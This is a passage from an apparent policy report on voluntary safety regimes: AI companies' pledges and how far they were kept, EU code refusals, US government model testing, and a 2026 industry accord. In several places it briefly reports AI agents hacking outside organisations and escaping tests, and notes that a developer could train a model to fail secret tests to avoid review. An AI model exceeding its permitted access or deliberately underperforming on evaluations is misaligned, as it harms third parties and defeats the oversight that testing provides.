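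Business customers probably push suppliers towards openness. Copper Horse also tracks 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, and 44 of them (92 per cent) have a disclosure policy. A company that buys thousands of devices can require a policy in the contract, which a household cannot do. The comparison is only suggestive, because Copper Horse chose the 48 makers itself and they may be unusually prominent.

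Household buyers seem to put much less pressure on firms, even when they are buying a product for their own protection. Only 33 per cent of makers that mainly sell security products had a policy in 2025. The figure was 20 per cent for health and fitness devices, which can hold very private information, but 81 per cent for Wi-Fi and networking equipment and 88 per cent for televisions. If customers' concern about security or privacy were the main influence, security products and health devices should rank closer to the top. Makers of televisions and networking equipment may be larger and have more experience with software.

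There is little evidence on whether suffering an attack makes a company more open afterwards. Of the 156 companies in Amir and colleagues' sample, 58 had more than one attack, so researchers could check whether these companies disclosed later attacks more readily than earlier ones. A company that has been through one public breach may have better procedures for announcing the next, or it may be more reluctant to disclose because the first led to lawsuits.

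Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to hide an attack or to disclose it. Amir and colleagues suggest in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that litigation is probably the true reason for most silence, because lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. Yet high-tech companies, which they treat as facing a higher risk of lawsuits, accounted for 22 per cent of disclosed attacks and only 9 per cent of withheld ones. Shareholders can also sue a company for hiding bad news, so a company that expects lawsuits either way may prefer to disclose early. The researchers acknowledge that high-tech companies may instead be better at detecting and repairing attacks.

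Legal protection alone does not seem to persuade companies to share threat information. Non-federal membership in the threat-sharing service fell from 252 to 71 between 2020 and 2023, while the 2015 law was fully in force. The law's lapse in October 2025 appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly. That was a weak test, because the lapse was short and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it later did. A longer lapse could have a larger effect, especially on companies whose lawyers approve each exchange.

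## AI companies' pledges, and how far they were kept

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies made written safety promises to the White House, at a summit in Seoul, and under the European Union's code of practice. So few companies build advanced AI models that it is easy to name those that didn't sign. That is harder for the American cybersecurity pledge, because nobody knows how many software companies could have signed it.

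### Who promised what

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
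3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests.
7. Research the risks to society.
8. Use AI to tackle major social problems.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released. A company whose models never overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 could therefore have signed it while taking on few obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best.

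xAI, the French developer Mistral and all the Chinese developers are missing from the White House list. The White House gathered the signatures itself, mostly from American companies, so it may never have asked the Chinese ones.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 had a more international group of signers. The first sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, were not among them. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would prevent them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level.

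The European Commission lists 21 companies as signers of the EU's July 2025 code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models, so the small European companies on the list have much less to do than OpenAI.

Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the EU list. Any developer of a general-purpose model may sign, so a Chinese developer's absence is more significant here than its absence from the White House list. Only seven of the 16 White House signers are on the EU list, but some of the other nine may have no general-purpose model on the European market.

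### What the White House signers could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 signers. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points) and Apple lowest with 13 per cent (four points). Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date.

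A company earned a point only if it had itself published adequate evidence by 31 December 2024. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a score of zero may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing evidence.

This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and some signers had few models of their own to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so complete silence was not necessary. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which must be a mistake. Only five of the 16 companies scored above zero and none earned all three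 points, so the average could be at most 21 per cent.

High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and many earned the points for that reason. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 per cent. Every company described its model's capabilities, but doing so also helps to advertise the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements.

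Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The July signers had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Early joiners also did better in Climate Challenge, the voluntary programme for electric utilities.

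The kind of company may matter more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for leading AI developers, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. One company's score can't settle the question, but it gives no reason to think that signing early made companies more careful.

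The study has no scores from before the commitments and none for companies that did not sign, so it can't show how much the promises changed what the signers did. OpenAI, for example, might have earned most of its 25 points without signing.

### What the Seoul signers wrote down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It scored each against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

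Those industries had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

The frameworks are especially weak on the central Seoul promise, which was to define how much risk a company would accept. Every company scored below 25 per cent on this, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Many companies write that they "may consider" steps as important as pausing development, and leave unclear who would decide. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

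Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly, and a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.

### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the grades beside each company's signatures. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

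| Company | White House | Seoul | EU code | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google (graded as Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | F | 0.65 |
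| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | F | 0.33 |

The three companies that signed everything did best on the index. Mistral signed the whole EU code but came last, even though companies could earn credit for signing the code and the Seoul commitments. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but, according to the institute, still had no published safety framework.

Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in December, Meta's score has risen from 1.10 to 1.32, partly because it published a more detailed framework. xAI's score has fallen from 1.17 to 0.65, although xAI signed the EU's safety chapter and Meta refused to. Legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching, and the institute notes that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated frameworks at that time. Meta's improvement may therefore owe more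 to law than to any voluntary promise.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but the experts chose how much weight to give each one, so another panel could have ranked the lower companies differently.

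Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose. The average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100. But Stanford had made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, so the fall does not show that the same companies became more secretive.

| Scoring | Companies | What it judges | Result |
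|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Companies' published evidence on 30 yes-or-no indicators | Mean of 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | The text of safety frameworks, on 65 weighted criteria | Median of 18% |
| Stanford CRFM | 13 | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | Mean of 41 out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Public evidence, test results and survey answers, graded by experts | C+ to F |

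The averages can't be compared, because Wang and colleagues give a full point for a published bug bounty, which would count for very little in a comparison with nuclear safety. The rankings also differ, with IBM first in Stanford's index but seventh in the White House study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are near the top of both the White House study and the AI Safety Index, and this agreement is better evidence than any single score.

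### Refusing the EU code

The EU code provides the clearest evidence of why AI companies refuse pledges, because Meta and xAI gave reasons for refusing all or part of it.

Meta's Joel Kaplan objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that went beyond the AI Act. He also argued that the code would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. When xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter, it said other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

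The European Commission had warned that companies that refused to sign the code should expect closer scrutiny, because it would know less about how they comply with the Act. They must also explain why their own measures are enough, for example by comparing them with the code's. For companies that signed, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. The warning applies to Meta for the whole code and to xAI for transparency and copyright.

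The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name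 the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one.

The Commission lists only 22 signers, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received copyright questions had probably not signed. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Signers could also have met either criterion, so the count does not prove that the Commission singled out non-signers.

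Signing the code evidently does not protect a company from questions after a serious incident, since the first two companies to be publicly questioned about specific incidents had both signed it. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

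No AI Act case against Meta or xAI had become public by early December 2026. The Commission did take other action against Meta. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes an order to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements. Neither case concerns the AI Act, and signing the code would not have settled either.

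The promised closer scrutiny of non-signers is therefore not yet visible. It may be happening in private, since the Commission has not named the companies it questioned in August. A shortage of staff may also be limiting it. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since given the Commission other urgent work.

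### Open weights, capacity and politics

Meta's business model is one possible reason for its refusal. In 2025 Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor everyone who uses it, so promises about safety after release are harder to keep. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, and none of them signed.

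Mistral is a strong counterexample, because it is also known for open weights and it signed all three chapters. Meta itself has moved towards closed models. It kept the weights of its first Muse Spark model private in April 2026. By October it had published the weights of a small model but had not said whether it would do so for Muse Wonder, its most capable (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If open weights were the main obstacle, this shift should have weakened Meta's reason for refusing, but Meta still has not signed. It may want to keep the option of opening its best models later.

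A lack of capacity explains even less. Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and could afford the staff to comply, while much smaller companies signed. The AI Safety Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, yet xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which should be the hardest one for a company short of safety staff to sign.

Capacity may better explain whether companies keep their promises. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum did best on the White House commitments, while Mistral, which is much smaller than Google or Meta, signed the EU code and performed badly. But money is not enough, since Apple also did badly despite its wealth, though its late signature is a partial excuse.

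Political stance is harder to test. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments as well as the September 2026 accord, so it does not oppose voluntary regimes in general. It has also accepted some monitoring by a European regulator. ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, for its new AI agent. The agreement carries some weight because the ICO can enforce data protection law. But it covered only one product that Meta was launching in Britain, and the statement does not specify what Meta must report.

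A narrower explanation, that Meta objects to the EU's approach to AI as the American government does, does not explain why Meta refused to sign the code when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Those four companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition to international regulation. Politics may have made it easier for Meta to refuse.

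The Chinese developers' motives are less clear. Z.ai signed a pledge in Seoul, which suggests that Chinese companies do not avoid foreign pledges on principle. The Future of Life Institute says that they largely leave safety to government guidance. If so, a European code might seem to offer them little. They may also care less about European customers than American companies do.

The code's contents explain xAI's choice better than any of these three theories, because xAI signed one chapter and objected to the others. Copyright could have worried Meta too, since authors had sued it over the books it used to train its models. But if copyright had been Meta's only concern, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta refused all three chapters, which suggests a broader objection, either to the safety measures themselves or to giving the Commission a detailed standard for judging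 its conduct.

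## Government testing of AI models from 2024 to 2026

Wang and colleagues could score AI companies only on evidence the companies had published. Under a testing agreement, government staff test the model directly, often before the public can use it.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from May 2026, describes what developers give CAISI, the American testing centre. CAISI can test a model before release, while the developer can still fix faults before anyone exploits them, and again afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. These help testers measure how well a model could assist with a cyberattack, since the public version would usually refuse. The agreements also allow classified testing, so officials can use secret information that a private auditor would not normally see. Specialists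 from other agencies may take part.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. One aim of the agreements is "voluntary product improvements", but NIST did not say how many evaluations had led a developer to change anything.

UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, also tests models with developers' consent. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that UK AISI found Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours.

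### From two companies to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration later renamed it and gave it new instructions, and the centre renegotiated its existing partnerships to match. A company that agrees to testing under one administration may therefore have to accept different terms under the next.

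Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, about 20 months after the first two firms. By then AI models had become much better at hacking. Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and the New York Times had reported that the administration was considering a review system for such models.

Ball and Frazier, whose article appeared on the day of the new agreements, doubted that the president could make such a review compulsory. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require tests. The act lets a president collect information about supply chains and direct industry to produce what national defence needs. Ball and Frazier thought that forcing a company to hand over an AI model fits neither purpose.

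They thought that companies would volunteer anyway, partly to forestall a compulsory scheme. But if they were right about the law, the threat of such a scheme was fairly weak. Their other reason, which may have mattered more, was that a developer that skipped a government test would take much of the blame if criminals then used its model in a wave of attacks. The three companies may also have started negotiating before anyone proposed a compulsory review, so the timing does not show which motive was stronger.

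### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", a first group of approved users. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security would design a classified test of hacking ability. They would also decide how well a model had to perform to count as a "covered frontier model". The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

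An earlier draft proposed 90 days. The White House withdrew it in May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider, according to reporting cited in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

A longer review gives companies more reason to opt out. Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 and an update in July, about three months later. A 90-day review could have taken up most of that interval, while a company that opted out would have faced no delay. A 30-day review would cause much less delay, and perhaps none if the company's own final checks take as long. The 30 days are also an upper limit, so a company that offered a week's access would arguably still be taking part.

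Some senators thought the order was too weak, including Josh Hawley, who wanted to make testing compulsory. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

### Anthropic switches off two models

Later that month the government used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's two most capable models. Anthropic found the order so impractical to enforce that it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). The order may have been impractical because the provider of an online service rarely knows its users' nationality. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the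 models returned.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the end of June, at the government's request, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. This account comes from *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department's export-control office. Export control was not among the three laws that Ball and Frazier had discussed as ways the president might compel testing. The government therefore had more power over companies than it had appeared to have in May. It could not make a company submit a model for testing, but it could make selling an untested one very difficult. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that the result was a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse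 once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

### Meta, the last large holdout

On 22 June the New York Times reported that officials had been pressing Meta by email to sign a testing agreement. Meta was the only major American developer without one. Its spokesman, Francis Brennan, said that the company was still working through the details and that "we hope to sign the agreement soon", according to Quartz. Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told the Times that such talks were "standard practice", Herald Business reported.

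Meta may not have been the only major company that did not participate, depending on which companies count as major. The reports name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI as participants, but not Amazon, although it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

Meta did not explain which details were holding it up. The Next Web suggested that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would want to keep its newest designs to itself. Meta had also recently had a breach that put training secrets at risk, which could make it more cautious about giving outsiders access. But five of its competitors had signed, even though they also have secrets to protect.

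Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December. They may have signed one privately, or Meta may have decided it no longer needed one. Meta stayed involved in the process, attending a White House meeting on testing in August. It had released the update to its model on 9 July, 17 days after the Times report (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). It is not known whether officials tested the update first.

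### Did participants pay for taking part?

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on the same day as Meta's update, after an initial period of restricted access. Anthropic had lost sales of its two best models for part of June. Both companies had worked with government testers since 2024, while Meta, which had no announced agreement, released its model without any reported restriction. On its face, the comparison suggests that firms that take part in testing face restrictions and lost sales that other firms avoid.

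That conclusion has several problems. Export controls apply to a company whether or not it has signed a testing agreement, so staying out would not have protected Anthropic. The government also had the most reason to restrict the models that were best at hacking, and the companies that made those models happened to be the earliest participants. The same self-selection problem made Responsible Care's members look dirtier than other chemical firms. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also joined, and none is known to have received a similar order.

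Politics may have played a part too. According to Herald Business, Trump said in an interview that June that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, which implies that he once did. A government that distrusted a company might restrict its models whatever the tests found.

The claim would be much stronger if officials had restricted a model because of what they found in a voluntary test, but had not restricted an equally capable model from a firm that had opted out. No such case is public. Testing could even have helped Anthropic, because officials who already knew its models may have needed less time to agree on what to fix.

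### The August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for voluntary testing. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it presented the framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were essentially relying on memory.

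The White House planned to give details only to companies in the process. Semafor pointed out that a company that was not at the meeting would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington was quietly choosing which companies got a head start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

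The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and so escape review, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But neither risk justifies hiding the rules on how to join, how long testers may keep a model or what they may do with the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

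Outsiders also can't count the companies that refuse testing, because the threshold for a covered model is classified. If a company never submits a model, outsiders can't tell whether it refused or the model fell below the threshold. Even the EPA's flawed chemical programmes published lists of chemicals without a sponsor.

The framework has at least one large exemption. According to 高, two people who attended the August meeting said it would not cover open-weight models for now. A developer could therefore keep a model out of the scheme by letting anyone download it, much as Tesla's Level 2 label kept its software out of the federal self-assessment programme. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model if a danger emerges, but it can't recall an open one, so testing before release is more valuable for open models.

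The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release. This gap mattered because such harm had already occurred during companies' own testing. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents. An agreement to let officials examine a finished model might not cover that testing. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that did not.

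### A government tells companies to stay out

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

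According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped all British testing, since UK AISI had tested the original Mythos by early May.

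The order in which governments test a model matters because time before release is short. If American officials use the full 30 days and the company then releases the model at once, UK AISI can test it only after the public has it. The institute would still learn what the model can do, but too late to get faults fixed before release.

The White House is not known to have cited any law when it made its request, but Anthropic had good reason to comply. The June order had barred foreign nationals, presumably including British testers, from Anthropic's best models, and had shown how much a dispute with the administration could harm the company.

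By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to the Telegraph. Neither company had publicly objected to UK AISI's methods, fees or secrecy, and no British rule had changed, so the usual reasons for opting out, such as cost and liability, seem to have little to do with this case. Anthropic was choosing between two governments, and seems to have sided with the one that had more power over it. It is not known whether OpenAI also complied, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment on the reversal.

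### Who directs the American testers

The White House's intervention adds to doubts about the independence of CAISI, which became CAISSI later in 2026. The centre belongs to NIST, the federal standards institute, which has long been known for its technical work. But NIST's announcement describes the centre as working under the direction of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the renegotiated agreements reflect his instructions. News that a White House office wanted informal reports from the centre's officials added to these doubts.

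The June order also gave the centre's parent department only a consulting role in designing the classified test. In August the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick shared responsibility for dealing with the companies. A company worried about its secrets might want to know which of them would see its model and what else they might use the information for.

Political control could distort testing. Officials could hold up a model from a company the president dislikes, or pass one from a company he favours. There is no public evidence that the centre has done either. But outsiders can't see the tests, so they have to trust the people who ordered them.

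The centre also depends on the companies because testing is voluntary. A developer that thinks a report is unfair can refuse to submit its next model, so the testers have a reason to be tactful. A legal duty to submit models would end this dependence but leave the testers just as dependent on politicians. These concerns did not stop five large developers from signing, although they could have been among the "details" that Meta left unexplained.

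### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began with a conversation at a state dinner, where Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the companies met Trump the following week. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. This account came from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment on it.

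The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems that it should not enter.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor that checks them again.
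4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. The accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates.

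The deadlines were set on 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

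Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is a little odd. An auditor hired this early could help write better standards, but could also end up checking a company against whatever that company found convenient. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover also remain undefined.

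Under Responsible Care, outside certification of members' management systems had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. There is little reason to expect a better result from the accord if its auditors only confirm that a company has written procedures. They could achieve more by testing whether the company's controls stop a model from breaking into other systems.

### Success, or a low bar?

By the end of 2026 nearly every leading American developer had joined at least one of these two voluntary regimes. The table compares the publicly known testing agreements, as reported in June, with the signatures on the accord.

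| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | No |
| Meta | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Yes |
| Amazon | None announced | No |

Supporters of the accord can point out that it brought in Meta and xAI, which had refused all or part of the EU's code. It also covers hacking during training and testing, which the summer's incidents had shown to be a real danger. Within ten weeks it had dates that journalists can check. Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a demanding text might have drawn fewer signatures and no audits.

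Critics can answer that the companies agreed to very little. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". A company that helps write a pledge can make sure it is able to meet the terms. Three months before Meta led the drafting of this one, officials were pressing it to accept tests it did not control.

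Meta's behaviour supports the critics, because it was less willing to join regimes that gave outsiders more control. It signed quickly when it would choose and pay its own auditor, took much longer over an agreement that would give officials its models, and refused a code that a regulator would use to judge its conduct.

Microsoft is an exception to this pattern. It did not sign the accord, although it accepted government testing and signed the EU's code, both of which are more demanding. Its reasons are unclear, but the burden of complying is unlikely to be one of them. It may have disliked signing a text drafted by a competitor, or seen little to gain from a promise weaker than those it had already made. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that it takes safety less seriously than the six signers.

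The testing agreements have been a modest success. Each one obliges a company to let outsiders examine its product, and the number of companies that accepted this rose from two to five while the government was considering something stricter. The accord's six signatures are much weaker evidence of success, because companies could sign without showing anything to an outsider. An auditor's report that led a company to delay or change a model would be better evidence. Under the accord, however, those reports go to the company's own board, so the public may not learn of one unless the company publishes it.

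## Sales, share prices and rivals' behaviour: whether holdouts gain

A firm can gain from staying out of a voluntary regime in four ways:

1. It saves the cost of the tests and of the staff who run them.
2. It can release its product sooner than a firm that waits for results.
3. It can win customers who want the untested product, perhaps because participants have restricted theirs or stopped selling it.
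4. It shares the industry's good name, which participants pay to maintain.

A holdout may also lose contracts with buyers who insist on tests, face lawsuits after an accident and attract closer attention from regulators. The gains from opting out tend to come early, while a lawsuit may come years later, if at all.

Earlier release can be worth far more than the saving on tests. Suppose that testing costs $2 million and takes 20 days, and that the product earns $1 million a day until a competitor's product replaces it. Skipping the tests is then worth $22 million, of which $20 million comes from the earlier release. If buyers who account for 5 per cent of the profit refuse an untested product, the holdout loses $50,000 a day, which cancels the gain after 440 days of sales. The holdout therefore comes out ahead if the product is replaced after six months, but not if it sells for ten years.

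### Profits inside and outside a voluntary programme

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared the profits of American chemical firms that joined 33/50, the EPA's programme on toxic releases, with those of firms that did not. After correcting for self-selection, they found that joining lowered a firm's current return on investment but raised its expected long-run profitability. Both effects were statistically significant.

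According to Khanna and Damon, firms took part to gain public recognition and for the chance to avoid future liabilities and the costs of compulsory rules. Those savings would come later than the spending on cleaner equipment, which fits the pattern in profits. But expected profits are a forecast, and participants could have paid to prepare for compulsory rules that never came.

The disagreement over whether 33/50 reduced pollution also affects this result. If participants cut their releases no more than they would have anyway, as some later researchers argued, the programme can hardly have caused much extra spending. The fall in current returns might then have another cause, such as older plants that needed replacing.

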